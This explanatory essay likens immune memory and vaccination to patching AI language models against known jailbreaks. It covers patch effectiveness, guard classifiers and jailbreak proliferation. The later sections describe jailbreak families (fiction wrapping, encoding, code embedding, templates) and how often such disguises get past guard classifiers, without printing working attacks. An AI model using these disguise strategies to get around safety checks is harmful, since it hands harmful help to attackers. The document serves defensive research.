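# Immune memory as a model for patching AI systems against known jailbreaks

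## Immune memory, jailbreaks and what it means to patch a model

Immune memory is the body's ability to respond faster and more strongly to a pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) it has encountered before. It is why most people catch measles only once and why vaccines work. Developers of AI language models also need to defend against attacks they have seen before. They train their models to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon, but people write inputs, called jailbreaks, that get the help anyway. Once a developer has seen a jailbreak work, it can make a patch, which is a change to the model or to a filter around it that makes the attack fail the next time. Some researchers have modeled patches on immune memory.

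A developer might find a conversation in which a user hid a harmful request inside a piece of fiction and the model complied. The developer trains the model on that conversation, with a refusal in place of the answer, and the model then refuses. But it may not refuse when someone sends the same trick with the characters renamed and the sentences reworded. The immune system has the same problem. Each winter's influenza virus is rarely exactly the same as the last one, and how much an old infection helps against a new strain (immunologists call this cross-protection) varies a good deal. The comparison could therefore be hopeful or discouraging, depending on how immune memory works.

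### From the first infection to the second

Measles infected the whole population of the Faroe Islands in 1781 and did not return until 1846. *Immunological memory and the secondary immune response*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, recounts that almost all of the 5,000 inhabitants born in between then fell ill, but the 98 people still alive from 1781 did not, because they were still immune after 65 years.

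Immune memory persists as a population of lymphocytes, white blood cells of two main kinds, B cells and T cells. Each lymphocyte carries a single type of receptor on its surface. The receptor binds a small site, called an epitope, on an antigen, which is usually a protein or a sugar from the pathogen. One protein can have many epitopes. According to W. W. Norton's *Principles of adaptive immunity*, a person has lymphocytes of at least 100 million different specificities at any one time. The body creates this variety before any infection by joining gene segments more or less at random. During an infection, the few cells whose receptors happen to fit the antigen multiply. Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed this idea, called clonal selection, in the 1950s.

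At first, few cells have a receptor that fits a given antigen, perhaps a few hundred in a mouse. Once activated, a lymphocyte divides two to four times a day for three to five days, producing about 1,000 descendants with the same receptor. These mature into working cells. B cells become plasma cells, which secrete antibody, a free-floating form of the receptor that coats the pathogen. Some T cells kill infected cells, while helper T cells supply signals that B cells need. This takes about a week, and the person may well be ill in the meantime.

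The B cells also change as they multiply. In the lymph nodes they mutate the genes for their own receptors. Janeway, Travers and Walport (2001) explain in *Immunological memory* that the cells that bind the antigen most tightly take up more of it, get more help from T cells and outgrow the rest. This process is called affinity maturation, and T-cell receptors do not go through it. Affinity maturation matters for the comparison with AI because the body keeps a record of the first infection and also ends up with antibodies that bind better than the ones it started with.

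When the infection is over, most of the new cells die. Some plasma cells settle in the bone marrow and go on secreting antibody for years, and some B and T cells remain as memory cells. Janeway and colleagues estimate that B cells able to respond to the antigen are then 10 to 100 times as common as before the infection, and T cells 100 to 1,000 times. If the pathogen returns, the antibody already in the blood is often enough to stop it. If it isn't, the memory cells divide and mature in a secondary response, which starts with many more cells and better receptors than the first.

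Antibody becomes detectable four to seven days after a first exposure and one to three days after a second, according to the teaching site TeachMePhysiology. BCcampus' *Specific (Adaptive) Primary and Secondary Immune Responses* puts the antibody peak at about 7 to 10 days the first time and about 3 to 5 the second. Measured responses in people can be slower. In *Non-cross-reactive epitopes dominate the humoral immune response to COVID-19 vaccination*, Wietschel, Fechtner and colleagues (2024) followed 46 hospital workers in Greifswald, Germany, none of whom had had COVID-19, and took blood on the day of each vaccine dose and 7 and 14 days later. Antibody peaked on day 14 after the first dose and on day 7 after the second, though these dates are coarse because there were only two draws after each dose. Two weeks after the second dose, the median person had 32 times as much antibody as two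 weeks after the first.

Over the next six to ten months the level fell by a factor of 24, and a third dose raised it only to about the earlier peak. One possible reason is that antibody already in the blood holds the response down. Hoormann, Becza and colleagues (2026), in *The Magnitude of the Secondary B Cell Response*, measured memory B cells and antibody in 20 people before and after a second dose. The number of memory cells beforehand did not predict the outcome, but people with more antibody beforehand had smaller relative rises in both. Part of this is probably because the relative rise in antibody is calculated by dividing by the starting level, and the sample is small. Everyone in the group still gained from the second dose.

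The online textbook Microbiology and Immunology illustrates the change in affinity with round figures of 10⁻⁶ early in a response and 10⁻⁹ late. Smaller values mean tighter binding, so this is a thousandfold gain.

Immune memory is specific to the antigen that produced it. W. W. Norton describes the standard demonstration, in which researchers inject an animal with antigen A, wait, then inject A together with a new antigen B. The response to A is rapid and intense, while the response to B looks like any first response. People can also still get sick when their immune memory lasts for decades. Shane Crotty, an immunologist at the La Jolla Institute for Immunology in California, found memory B cells in people more than 60 years after their smallpox vaccinations, and he thinks memory after COVID-19 vaccination lasts for years too. In McCurry-Schmidt's article *We're taking a closer look at immune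 'memory'*, he says of the continuing infections that "the problem is that the virus is changing." Old exposures can also influence the response to new strains, an effect called imprinting.

### Learning from harm and learning in advance

Infection builds immune memory, but the person has to go through the disease. People looked for a safer way to gain protection long before anyone knew about lymphocytes. Janeway, Travers and Walport (2001), in *The importance of immunological memory in fixing adaptive immunity in the genome*, describe variolation, in which healthy people received dried material from smallpox sores. Most got a mild case and were then safe from a worse one. Edward Jenner later used cowpox, a milder virus that shares some antigens with smallpox. The Salk polio vaccine contains virus killed with formalin, and the Sabin vaccine contains live but weakened virus. Each method deliberately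 exposes the body to something less dangerous than the disease.

The two kinds of memory work together. In *Safety and humoral responses to BNT162b2 mRNA vaccination* (2021), people who had already had COVID-19 had antibody levels after one vaccine dose that were about ten times as high as those of never-infected people after two doses.

Patching a model after an observed attack corresponds to infection, because the developer learns from an attack that has already given somebody a harmful answer. Vaccination corresponds to red teaming, in which the developer's own testers, or people it hires, attack the model before outsiders do, and the developer trains the model on whatever works. The match is good but not perfect, because a vaccine maker has to make the virus harmless, while a tester can use a jailbreak at full strength without the answer being released. Cowpox protected people against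 smallpox because the two are similar, and a tester's attack is also useful only to the extent that it resembles what outsiders will write.

### Where a patch can live

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Developers first set the weights by training on enormous amounts of text. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen to shift its behaviour. Refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixed with ordinary requests paired with helpful answers so that the model doesn't start refusing everything.

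Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a jailbreak of a model with this training as a transformation of a base prompt, which is the harmful request in plain words. The transformation produces a different prompt, for example by adding text at the end or by encoding the request. A human or automatic judge then decides whether the model's response counts as a success for the attacker. Jailbreaks that use the same general strategy, such as role-play or encoding, form an attack family. A variant is a jailbreak that belongs to a known family but differs in wording, format or encoding from the examples used to build the defence.

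Tuesday's user could keep Monday's request and change the disguise, or keep the disguise and use it for a new request. A patch that blocks one of these attempts might not block the other.

The developer can patch the model most directly by changing its weights. They add Monday's conversation to the fine-tuning data, perhaps along with many similar attacks that a language model has generated from it (a step called proliferation), and train again. Nothing extra has to run when users send messages. But the same weights produce everything else the model does, so the developer has to check that the new version hasn't got worse at something unrelated.

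A second option is a guard classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The developer can retrain the guard and leave the main model alone. A guard on the output side also has an advantage against disguises: however strange the request looked, the answer may be in plain language. (It may not, if the attacker asked for the answer in code.)

The third is an external memory bank that holds past attacks or the model's internal states while it processed them. Software compares each new input with the entries and, if the match is close, blocks the input or warns the model. A patch can be a single new entry, which requires no training and is just as easy to delete. How well this works depends on the similarity measure. A measure that is too strict lets reworded attacks through, while one that is too loose matches so many harmless requests that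 users start to complain.

### Measuring protection

Epidemiologists have a standard formula for how well a vaccine works, and it carries over to patches:

effectiveness = 1 − (risk with protection ÷ risk without protection)

Halloran, Struchiner and Longini (1997), in *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines*, write a vaccine's protective effect as one minus the relative risk. Risk can be the number of cases divided by the number of people at risk, as in slides that the Dutch Ministry of Health released. The slides use "efficacy" for the reduction in the formula and "effectiveness" for protection under ordinary conditions. Figures for patches tend to come from test sets, so a strict epidemiologist might call them efficacies, but one word is enough for both here.

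Vaccine Confident's *Using Numbers to Communicate COVID-19 Risk to Patients* quotes trial figures for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, in which 0.04% of vaccinated people and 0.88% of those on placebo fell ill. Effectiveness was therefore 1 − (0.04 ÷ 0.88), or about 95%. This means there were about 95% fewer cases than there would have been without the vaccine, not that it protected 95% of people and did nothing for the rest. The absolute difference was only 0.84 percentage points, because few people in the trial fell ill either way.

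For a patch, the natural counterpart to risk is the attack success rate. (Epidemiologists also use the term "attack rate", but for the share of people who fall ill.) Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attacker got an answer, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per request. They found one comparison of two jailbreak methods in which the first had 392 tries per request and the second had one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

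The number of tries can matter more than the jailbreak. Chu and colleagues sent 160 plainly worded requests, with no disguise, to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat once each and counted 31% as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each, with the model set to give more random answers, and got at least one success on 83% of them.

Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two clearly within the policy. A patch that stopped the model from answering all ten would score 100% on the formula, even though at least two of the ten would be false refusals (refusals of harmless requests).

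Errors by the judge can also distort the results. In a worked example from the same paper, two systems each fail on exactly half the requests. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each reports failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it misses more failures than it wrongly flags in the first system and does the reverse in the second. If 60% were a model's score before a patch and 46% its score after, the formula would give an effectiveness of 23% for a patch that did nothing.

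Even with perfect judges and sensible requests, a vaccine's 95% and a patch's 95% would be different quantities. The trial figure is a person's risk over a period of weeks or months, during which that person met the virus some unknown number of times, or never. A success rate per attempt covers a single exposure, and an attacker can make as many attempts as time and money allow. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Here is what that does to a patch that cuts *p* from 10% to 1%:

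| Attempts per request | Success without patch | Success with patch | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 85% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 37% |
| 392 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

Every row describes the same patch. Only a patch that reduced *p* to zero would stay as effective however often the attacker tried, and zero is hard to confirm by testing. A developer who runs the patched attack 300 times and sees 300 refusals still can't rule out a success rate of nearly 1% at 95% confidence.

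## How well immune memory protects against changed strains

The old people of the Faroe Islands were still protected from measles after 65 years partly because the virus had hardly changed. Measles vaccines from the 1960s still work today for the same reason. Influenza changes constantly, and people catch it repeatedly. *Influenza A(H3N2) Subclade K During the 2025–26 Season* reports that one subtype, A(H3N2), evolves faster than the other seasonal influenza viruses. That makes it a good test of how well immune memory protects against changed strains.

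### What a mutation does to an antibody

An antibody binds its epitope through many weak chemical contacts with particular amino acids, the units that make up a protein. If a mutation replaces one of those amino acids with a bulkier or oppositely charged one, some of the contacts fail and the antibody binds less tightly or not at all. Antibodies against other epitopes on the same protein still bind, so how much protection a person loses depends on how much of their antibody targets the epitope that changed.

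A single mutation in a virus can remove most of the protection that existing antibodies give. *Memory B cells, but not long-lived plasma cells, possess antigen specificities* (Purtha, Diamond and Bhattacharya, 2011) reports tests of serum, the liquid part of blood that contains antibody, from mice previously infected with West Nile virus. The serum was 8.5 times weaker against a variant that differed from the original virus by one amino acid, in the epitope that most of the protective antibody bound. The researchers also gave a microlitre of serum from vaccinated mice to mice that had never been exposed to the virus. All of these mice survived the original virus, compared with 5% of those given salt water. Against the variant, 56% survived with the serum and 35% without it, a difference that could well be chance.

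Protective antibodies against influenza mostly bind haemagglutinin, the protein the virus uses to attach to cells. Its head has five main antigenic sites, lettered A to E. Sites A and B lie at or beside the pocket that binds the cell, so an antibody there can block attachment. A mutation can add or remove a glycan, a chain of sugars that covers part of the surface and keeps antibodies off it. Once most people have antibodies to a strain, a virus with a mutation that makes those antibodies less effective can infect more people, so such mutations accumulate over the years, a process called antigenic drift.

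### Measuring how far a strain has moved

Researchers usually measure antigenic distance using ferrets, which catch human influenza. They infect a ferret with a known strain, take its serum and dilute it in steps until it no longer blocks the virus. In the standard test, haemagglutination inhibition, blocking means stopping the virus from clumping red blood cells together. The highest dilution that still blocks the virus is the titre. If the titre is 1 in 640 against the known strain and 1 in 80 against a new one, the reduction is eightfold.

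Another way is to skip the animals and compare the proteins. Li and Deem (2016), in *Influenza evolution and H3N2 vaccine effectiveness, with application to the 2014/2015 season*, use a measure called p-epitope:

p-epitope = changed residues in the dominant epitope ÷ residues in that epitope

A residue is an amino acid in its place in the protein, and the dominant epitope is whichever of the five sites has the largest share of changed residues. Site A has 19 residues and site B has 21, so four changes in B give 4 ÷ 21, or about 0.19. Li and Deem set this number against the effectiveness of the vaccine in healthy adults, for H3N2 seasons going back to 1971. The best straight line through the points was:

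effectiveness = 0.466 − 2.417 × p-epitope

A perfectly matched vaccine gets only 47%, then. Each change in site B takes off about 11.5 percentage points, and four changes use up the whole of it. The line has an R² of 0.75, meaning that p-epitope accounts for three quarters of the variation between seasons. Two common ferret measures reached 0.39 and 0.37. Here are some of the seasons, with the line's prediction worked out from Li and Deem's distances:

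| Season | p-epitope | Predicted effectiveness | Measured effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 0.095 | 24% | 9% |
| 2007 | 0.048 | 35% | 54% |
| 2008–09 | 0 | 47% | 51% |
| 2012–13 | 0.095 | 24% | 35% |
| 2014–15 | 0.191 | 0% | 14% |

The same distance corresponded to 9% effectiveness in one winter and 35% in another. Some of that difference is noise, since the 2004–05 figure rests on six cases among 40 unvaccinated people. But the fit also depends on where the epitope boundaries are drawn. R² fell to 0.53 when Li and Deem used another group's epitope map. *Influenza A H1N1 Pandemic Strain Evolution* reports that researchers have no agreed map for the H1N1 virus behind the 2009 pandemic, and considers three candidates.

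Billings, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Different antigenic distance metrics generate similar predictions of influenza vaccine response breadth*, compared p-epitope with three other measures, including the number of years between two strains. They used 54,101 pairs of titres, taken before and after vaccination, from 677 people. All four measures, even the count of years, predicted antibody levels about equally well. For H3N2, though, antibody levels fell much more gradually with p-epitope than with the other measures. Billings and colleagues suggest that some important changes lie outside the dominant sites, or that glycans matter, but they can't rule out chance. In all four models, the antibody levels people had before vaccination made a large difference.

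Antigenic distance may matter even less for how severe a flu season is. *Antigenic drift and epidemiological severity of seasonal influenza in Canada* found no significant link between the two, but with only seven or eight seasons for each virus, it would have detected only a strong link.

A more basic problem with p-epitope is the assumption that everyone's protection depends on whichever site the virus has changed most. This is roughly true of a mouse after one infection, but much less likely to be true of a forty-year-old who has had influenza many times.

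### Subclade K

A new branch of H3N2, subclade K, appeared in the spring and summer of 2025, after the World Health Organization had chosen the strains for the northern winter's vaccine. Its haemagglutinin differed from that of the H3N2 vaccine strain by 11 substitutions. *Interim 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness estimates with immuno-epidemiological considerations* (Separovic, Sabaiduc and colleagues, 2026) maps three of them to site A, four to site B and one to site D.

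H3N2 moves to a new antigenic cluster every 3.3 years on average, and changes at seven positions explain the major moves, according to *Reduced neutralising antibody responses against emerging 2025/26 influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 subclade D.3.1*. That study also found weaker antibody responses to H3N2 subclade K in blood taken from Finnish healthcare workers between August and October 2025. In September, the World Health Organization reported that serum from ferrets infected with the vaccine strain reacted poorly to subclade K. Canadian laboratories later got the same result, reported by Separovic and colleagues, who count an eightfold or greater reduction in reactivity as a mismatch. All 79 viruses from subclade K or its close relatives that they had both sequenced and tested were mismatched, and 61 of them showed at least a sixteenfold reduction.

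The genetic sequences suggested an equally poor match. Scotch, Faleye and colleagues (2026), in *Influenza A(H3N2) subclade K (J.2.4.1) viruses associated with a surge*, sequenced viruses from 27 patients at a university clinic in Arizona and compared them with the cell-grown vaccine strain. Their p-epitope model predicted that the vaccine would be 13% effective against 26 of the 27 viruses. But most of Canada's vaccine was grown in hens' eggs, and the egg-grown strain has one more difference from subclade K in site B. With four of the site's 21 positions changed, Li and Deem's line gives an effectiveness of practically zero.

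Human serum later gave better results than the ferret serum had. In *Antibodies Elicited by the 2025–2026 Influenza Vaccine*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested serum from 76 adults in Philadelphia, taken before and about a month after a dose of egg-based vaccine. The share with an antibody titre of 40 or more, a level that regulators consider likely to protect, rose from 39% to 71% against the vaccine strain and from 11% to 39% against subclade K.

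After vaccination, fewer people had protective titres against subclade K than against the vaccine strain, but fewer had them beforehand too. The vaccine raised a net 24 of the 76 people over the protective threshold of 40 for its own strain, and a net 22 for subclade K. The average titre after vaccination was 60 against the vaccine strain and 29 against subclade K, which is still below the threshold. That twofold gap was smaller than the gaps in ferrets, which were eightfold, sixteenfold or more. The group was not typical, since 69 of the 76 reported having had a vaccine the year before, and it included no children.

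### How the vaccine did in the field

Most field studies of influenza vaccines use a test-negative design. Doctors swab people who come in with a cough or fever, and researchers compare vaccination rates between those who test positive for influenza and those who test negative. In Canada, 303 of 1,696 people with H3N2 had been vaccinated, compared with 739 of 2,752 people who tested negative. The odds of vaccination were 303 to 1,393 in the first group and 739 to 2,013 in the second. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 0.59, which is used as an estimate of the relative risk, so the vaccine's effectiveness is about 41%.

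Separovic and colleagues estimated 40% after adjusting for age and other differences, with a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 49%. For subclade K alone, they estimated 37% (20% to 50%). Even the bottom of that interval is well above what the line predicts. The result was also ordinary for H3N2. Of eight earlier mid-season estimates from the same network, two were below 20%, three were between 40% and 45%, and three were between 54% and 62%.

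Lucaccioni, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance*, brought together data from 19 European countries. Effectiveness against influenza A was 25% to 45% across all ages and 47% to 72% in children. Against subclade K, it was 38% to 41% in three primary-care studies and 50% in a hospital study. The primary-care range includes a missing British estimate added by *Author’s correction for Euro Surveill. 2026;31(7)* (2026). *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* reports protection against emergency visits and hospital admissions of 72–75% for under-18s and 32–39% for adults. English children mostly get a live vaccine as a nasal spray, and Separovic and colleagues think this may partly explain their higher protection, but nobody has shown it.

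The lowest estimate of vaccine effectiveness came from Beijing. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K, Beijing, China*, estimated 23.5% (11.7% to 33.7%) in a season when subclade K made up 85% of the H3N2 viruses they sequenced. Before adjustment, their estimate was minus 41%, meaning influenza was more common among vaccinated people. School-age children were both the most vaccinated group and the one with the most influenza, and cases and vaccinations rose and fell over the same weeks. They were right to adjust for this, but an estimate that moves by 64 points deserves less weight than Canada's, which moved by one.

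Surprisingly, the vaccine appeared less effective against H1N1, the other influenza A virus in circulation, than against H3N2, even though it matched H1N1 and not H3N2. Ferret serum recognised 52 of the 53 Canadian H1N1 viruses that the laboratory tested, but effectiveness was only 31%. The interval is wide (3% to 50%), so the vaccine could have worked better against H1N1 than against H3N2, but most of the European studies also got between 25% and 35% for H1N1. The ferret test therefore did not reliably predict how well the vaccine protected people that season.

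### Why ferrets were a poor guide

In *Assessment of human immunity to A/H3N2 influenza subclade K during 2025 emergence*, Harvey, Welsh and colleagues tested the blood of 243 people in Britain and Norway, aged 1 to 105. Their ferret serum showed a large drift away from the vaccine strains, as other laboratories' had. But people of all ages already had some antibody that reacted with subclade K, and the vaccine raised it further. A laboratory ferret has usually been exposed to influenza only once, whereas by the age of 20 a person's immune system has seen it "an awful number of times", according to Ruth Harvey, who led the work at the Francis Crick Institute in London and spoke to Geddes (2026) for *What happened to the feared ‘subclade K’ flu strain?*

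After one infection, much of the antibody may bind a single site, as it did in the West Nile mice, and a few changes there make it much less effective. Someone who has had several different strains has antibodies against several sites, and each new strain boosts the antibodies that bind sites it shares with earlier ones. Subclade K had changes in sites A, B and D, but none in C or E on Separovic and colleagues' map. It also had parts that the haemagglutination test doesn't measure well, such as the stalk of the haemagglutinin protein and a second surface protein, neuraminidase. T cells can recognise infected cells by still other pieces of the virus.

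Some studies of human blood were less reassuring. Separovic and colleagues cite a preliminary analysis of 277 samples from hospital patients in Hong Kong, in which 18% had detectable neutralising antibody against subclade K and fewer than 1% had a titre of 40 or more. Liu and colleagues found only 11% of people above that level before vaccination. Many people probably had some antibody, but too little to count as protection, along with memory cells that could make more. If so, the vaccine did well because it reactivated an earlier immune response.

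Even immunity from a long history of influenza has limits. Harvey and her colleagues also tested whether serum from people who had received the seasonal flu vaccine could neutralise H5N1 viruses from American dairy cattle. Geddes reports that they found little or no cross-neutralising immunity.

### The reserve in memory B cells

In Purtha and colleagues' West Nile mice, the antibody in the serum came from long-lived plasma cells and worked poorly against the variant. The researchers then took memory B cells from the same kind of mice and stimulated them in a dish until they made antibody. This antibody neutralised the original virus and the variant equally well, although the mice had never been exposed to the variant. About 10% of the memory cells that recognised the relevant part of the virus bound the variant's version better than the original.

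This seems to be because the body selects the two kinds of cell differently. The B cells that bind most tightly tend to become long-lived plasma cells, while weaker binders can still become memory cells. *B-Cell Memory Responses to Variant Viral Antigens* describes evidence that most memory cells from the germinal centres, where B cells mutate and compete, bind the original antigen rather weakly. This seems to be a disadvantage if the same virus returns, but a varied collection of weaker binders is more likely to include one that fits a changed virus.

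To test this in living animals, Purtha and colleagues vaccinated mice with a piece of Japanese encephalitis virus, a relative of West Nile virus. They then gave some of the mice a drug that destroys memory B cells but spares plasma cells, waited for fresh B cells to grow back, and infected all the mice with West Nile virus. Three days later, both groups had the same amount of antibody against West Nile virus. By day eight, the mice without memory cells had clearly less. Memory cells had responded to a virus that was not in the vaccine, but this took several days, during which a virus can make its host ill.

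*Naturally enhanced neutralizing breadth against SARS-CoV-2 one year after infection* describes the same split between plasma cells and memory cells in people who have had COVID-19. It suggests that a vaccine dose turns their memory cells, which have kept improving since the infection, into new plasma cells. This would help explain why people who have had both the disease and a vaccine dose tend to cope well with later variants. The human evidence is less direct than the mouse evidence because researchers can't remove people's memory cells to test their role.

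### When the first infection shapes the later ones

Memory can also misdirect a response. The American virologist Thomas Francis noticed that people of a given age tended to have the most antibody against the influenza strains of their childhood, even after they had caught many others. In 1960 he called this "original antigenic sin". When a new strain arrives, memory cells that recognise parts it shares with the old one respond sooner and in greater numbers than cells that have never met an antigen. They take up much of the antigen and T-cell help, which leaves less for new cells that would bind the changed parts better. This helps the person if the shared parts are good targets, but if antibodies against those parts don't stop the virus, even a fast, strong response is of little use.

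Most immunologists now prefer the neutral word "imprinting" because the effect can strengthen or weaken protection. Separovic and colleagues think it did both with subclade K. In the late 1990s, H3N2 acquired three glycans in quick succession that covered site A. People first infected before then had developed antibodies against site A, while children born later developed antibodies against site B instead. Subclade K had several changes in site B. Like the vaccine strain, it had also lost one of the glycans over site A, so older people's antibodies could reach that site again.

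The patients' ages fit this explanation. Among the unvaccinated, people aged 30 and over made up 33% of subclade K cases but 62% of those who tested negative for influenza. This gap didn't appear for H1N1, though it should have if older people were simply meeting fewer infected people. The blood tests fit less well. Liu and colleagues found no major differences in antibodies against subclade K by year of birth, and Harvey and colleagues found little variation between age groups. Either imprinting protected the older Canadians through something those tests didn't detect, or the Canadian pattern has another cause. Separovic and colleagues present imprinting as a hypothesis that needs more work.

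Imprinting may also change how well a vaccine works. In the winter of 2018–19, a branch of H3N2 with two changes in site B reached Canada. *Paradoxical clade- and age-specific vaccine effectiveness during the 2018/19 influenza A(H3N2) epidemic* found that the vaccine's benefit varied with age and with the branch of the virus in ways that the match between vaccine and virus alone could not explain. The paper proposes that the strains people first caught in childhood regulate the vaccine's effect. The comparison with unvaccinated people also creates a statistical problem. If many of them already have good immunity, they get less influenza, and the vaccine looks less effective even if it works as well as ever.

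### Dengue

Misdirected immune memory usually does no worse than fail to help against influenza, but it can make dengue more dangerous. Dengue is a mosquito-borne virus with four types. A first infection gives long-lasting protection against the same type, but protection against the other three fades within months or a few years. After that, a second infection with a different type is more likely to be severe than the first.

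The main explanation is antibody-dependent enhancement. Antibodies from an earlier dengue infection bind the new type of the virus too weakly, or in too few places, to disable it. Certain immune cells have receptors for the tail end of antibodies, which they use to swallow whatever the antibodies have bound. These are the cells dengue infects best, so the antibodies carry live virus into cells where it can grow.

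This depends on how much antibody a person has. Leah Katzelnick and colleagues followed thousands of children in Nicaragua and reported in 2017 that the risk of severe dengue was more than seven times as high in children with a certain low-to-middling range of antibody as in children with none. Children with high levels were protected. A protected person can therefore become more likely to get severe dengue as their antibody declines, even if the virus hasn't changed.

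The dengue vaccine Dengvaxia had the same problem. The Philippines gave it to more than 800,000 children from 2016 on. In November 2017 its maker, Sanofi, announced that it protected people who had already had dengue but raised the risk of severe disease in those who had not. In the second group, the vaccine acted like a first infection. Health authorities then advised a blood test for past dengue before vaccination. Dengue shows that partial protection is not always better than none, but few pathogens behave this way, and vaccines against influenza and measles carry no comparable known risk.

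### Vaccines designed for breadth

A vaccine can prepare the immune system for many strains by including many of them. This works well if the list of strains is fairly short and doesn't change much. Gardasil 9 covers nine types of human papillomavirus, the cause of most cervical cancer. In the main trial, it prevented about 97% of the disease caused by the five types missing from the earlier version, among women who had not already caught them.

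Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, has been harder to vaccinate against because it has around 100 types. A vaccine against seven of them came into use for American children in 2000, and disease from those types fell steeply. Over the following years, disease from type 19A, which the vaccine didn't cover, became more common. A 13-type vaccine added 19A in 2010, and later versions cover 20 or more types. Children were far better off overall than before, but the types left out of the vaccine mattered more once it had suppressed the types they competed with.

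For influenza, a list is less promising because the next strain doesn't exist yet. Some researchers therefore target parts of the virus that rarely change, such as the stalk of haemagglutinin, but the immune system responds mainly to the head. One group of vaccines gets round this by using the same feature of immune memory that causes original antigenic sin. The first dose has a normal stalk with a head from an exotic bird virus, and the second has the same stalk with a different exotic head. Memory cells respond to the stalk because both doses share it. In a first human trial, published in full in 2021, volunteers made antibodies against the stalk that lasted at least a year and a half. The trial was too small to show whether they caught less influenza.

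A larger trial tested whether another candidate vaccine reduced influenza. The Israeli company BiondVax built the vaccine, M-001, from nine short stretches of influenza protein that hardly differ between strains. Earlier trials had shown immune responses to it. Some 12,400 people aged 50 and over then received either M-001 or a placebo, and the company followed them for up to two winters. In October 2020 it announced that the vaccine had not reduced influenza.

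## The case for learning from the first few attacks

BiondVax hoped its vaccine M-001 would work against flu strains that didn't exist yet. With ordinary flu vaccines, laboratories watch for new strains and manufacturers update the vaccine when the virus changes. Some AI researchers think developers should treat jailbreaks the same way. They expect people to break any fixed defence sooner or later, so they want developers to watch for new attacks and block each new kind after seeing a handful of examples.

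Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) named this idea and first tested it at scale in *Rapid Response*. Several of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They start from the poor record of fixed defences. Representation rerouting, one of the strongest at the time, alters a model's internal processing to stop it from producing harmful answers. People publicly broke it within hours of its release. In computer vision, researchers have spent a decade trying to stop small, deliberate changes to a picture from fooling image classifiers, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described the result of thousands of papers as "limited progress". Existing attacks often defeated a new defence once somebody had tuned them to it.

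Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* asks how a company could prevent disasters while its models can still be jailbroken. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* points out that developers usually harden a model, release it and leave the defence unchanged while attackers keep adapting. Anthropic has since improved its own guards, but its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* still says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

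There is also some direct evidence that fixed guards get worse with time. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. This increase may understate the problem, because many of the later attacks may have been old ones with a new request inside. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates, which the researchers sampled according to their popularity on a jailbreak-sharing website and combined with different harmful requests, so a popular template could recur for months.

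Attacks that differ more from a guard classifier's training data can get past it much more often. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama Guard, Meta's guard classifier, and it blocked 72% of them. They then disguised the same requests in three ways that the guard hadn't been trained on. It blocked 50% of those wrapped in a template, 20% of those embedded in computer code and 12% of those in a simple encoding.

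### From one attack to a thousand

Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a harmful answer afterwards but can't stop it in time. Checking every answer while the model writes it may be too slow or too expensive, for instance if a person has to do it. Somebody therefore gets the harmful answer before the developer learns of the attack.

Once the developer has found a successful attack, a language model summarises its strategy and writes a new attack that uses the same strategy to ask for something else. If the original hid a request for malware inside a story, the new one might hide a request for a forged document inside another story. Peng and colleagues repeated this about 1,000 times for each attack family, spreading the attempts over many harmful requests. They call this jailbreak proliferation. Automated red teaming also uses language models to write attacks, but its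 purpose is to find new kinds of attack, while proliferation produces more of a known kind.

The developer next adds an equal number of harmless requests. Peng and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT whose makers had removed inappropriate content. They fine-tuned a guard classifier on about 6,000 attacks from six families and 6,000 harmless requests. They then adjusted the guard's threshold, the score above which it blocks an input, until the whole system refused as often on the training data as it had before. Without this adjustment, the guard could have stopped more attacks just by blocking more inputs overall.

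Some of the generated attacks are poor copies. One was supposed to be a request for bomb-making instructions, but the model wrote a request for a device that would warn a community of an emergency. The example has the right disguise, but training a guard on it means labelling a fairly innocent request as an attack. Peng and colleagues show several such failures but don't say how common they are.

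In a lymph node, the responding cells multiply and mutate while the antigen stays the same. In this approach to patching, the attack multiplies and varies instead, and a single guard trains on all the variants. This variety is meant to teach the guard the attack's strategy rather than the wording of one example.

### Five defences with the same examples

Generated attacks can feed other defences too, and Peng and colleagues compared five. None of them changed the weights of the main model.

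The method just described, guard fine-tuning, started from Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that could already recognise many harmful requests in plain language.

The simplest alternative used regular expressions, which are rules for matching strings of characters. For each attack, a language model wrote a rule, and software checked that the rule matched the attack and none of a set of harmless requests. The model had up to five attempts to write a rule that passed. The finished system blocked any input that matched at least one rule.

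The embedding defence turned each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then learned a boundary between the embeddings of attacks and those of harmless requests. This method is quick to train, but it can't separate an attack from a harmless request if the embedding doesn't capture the difference between them.

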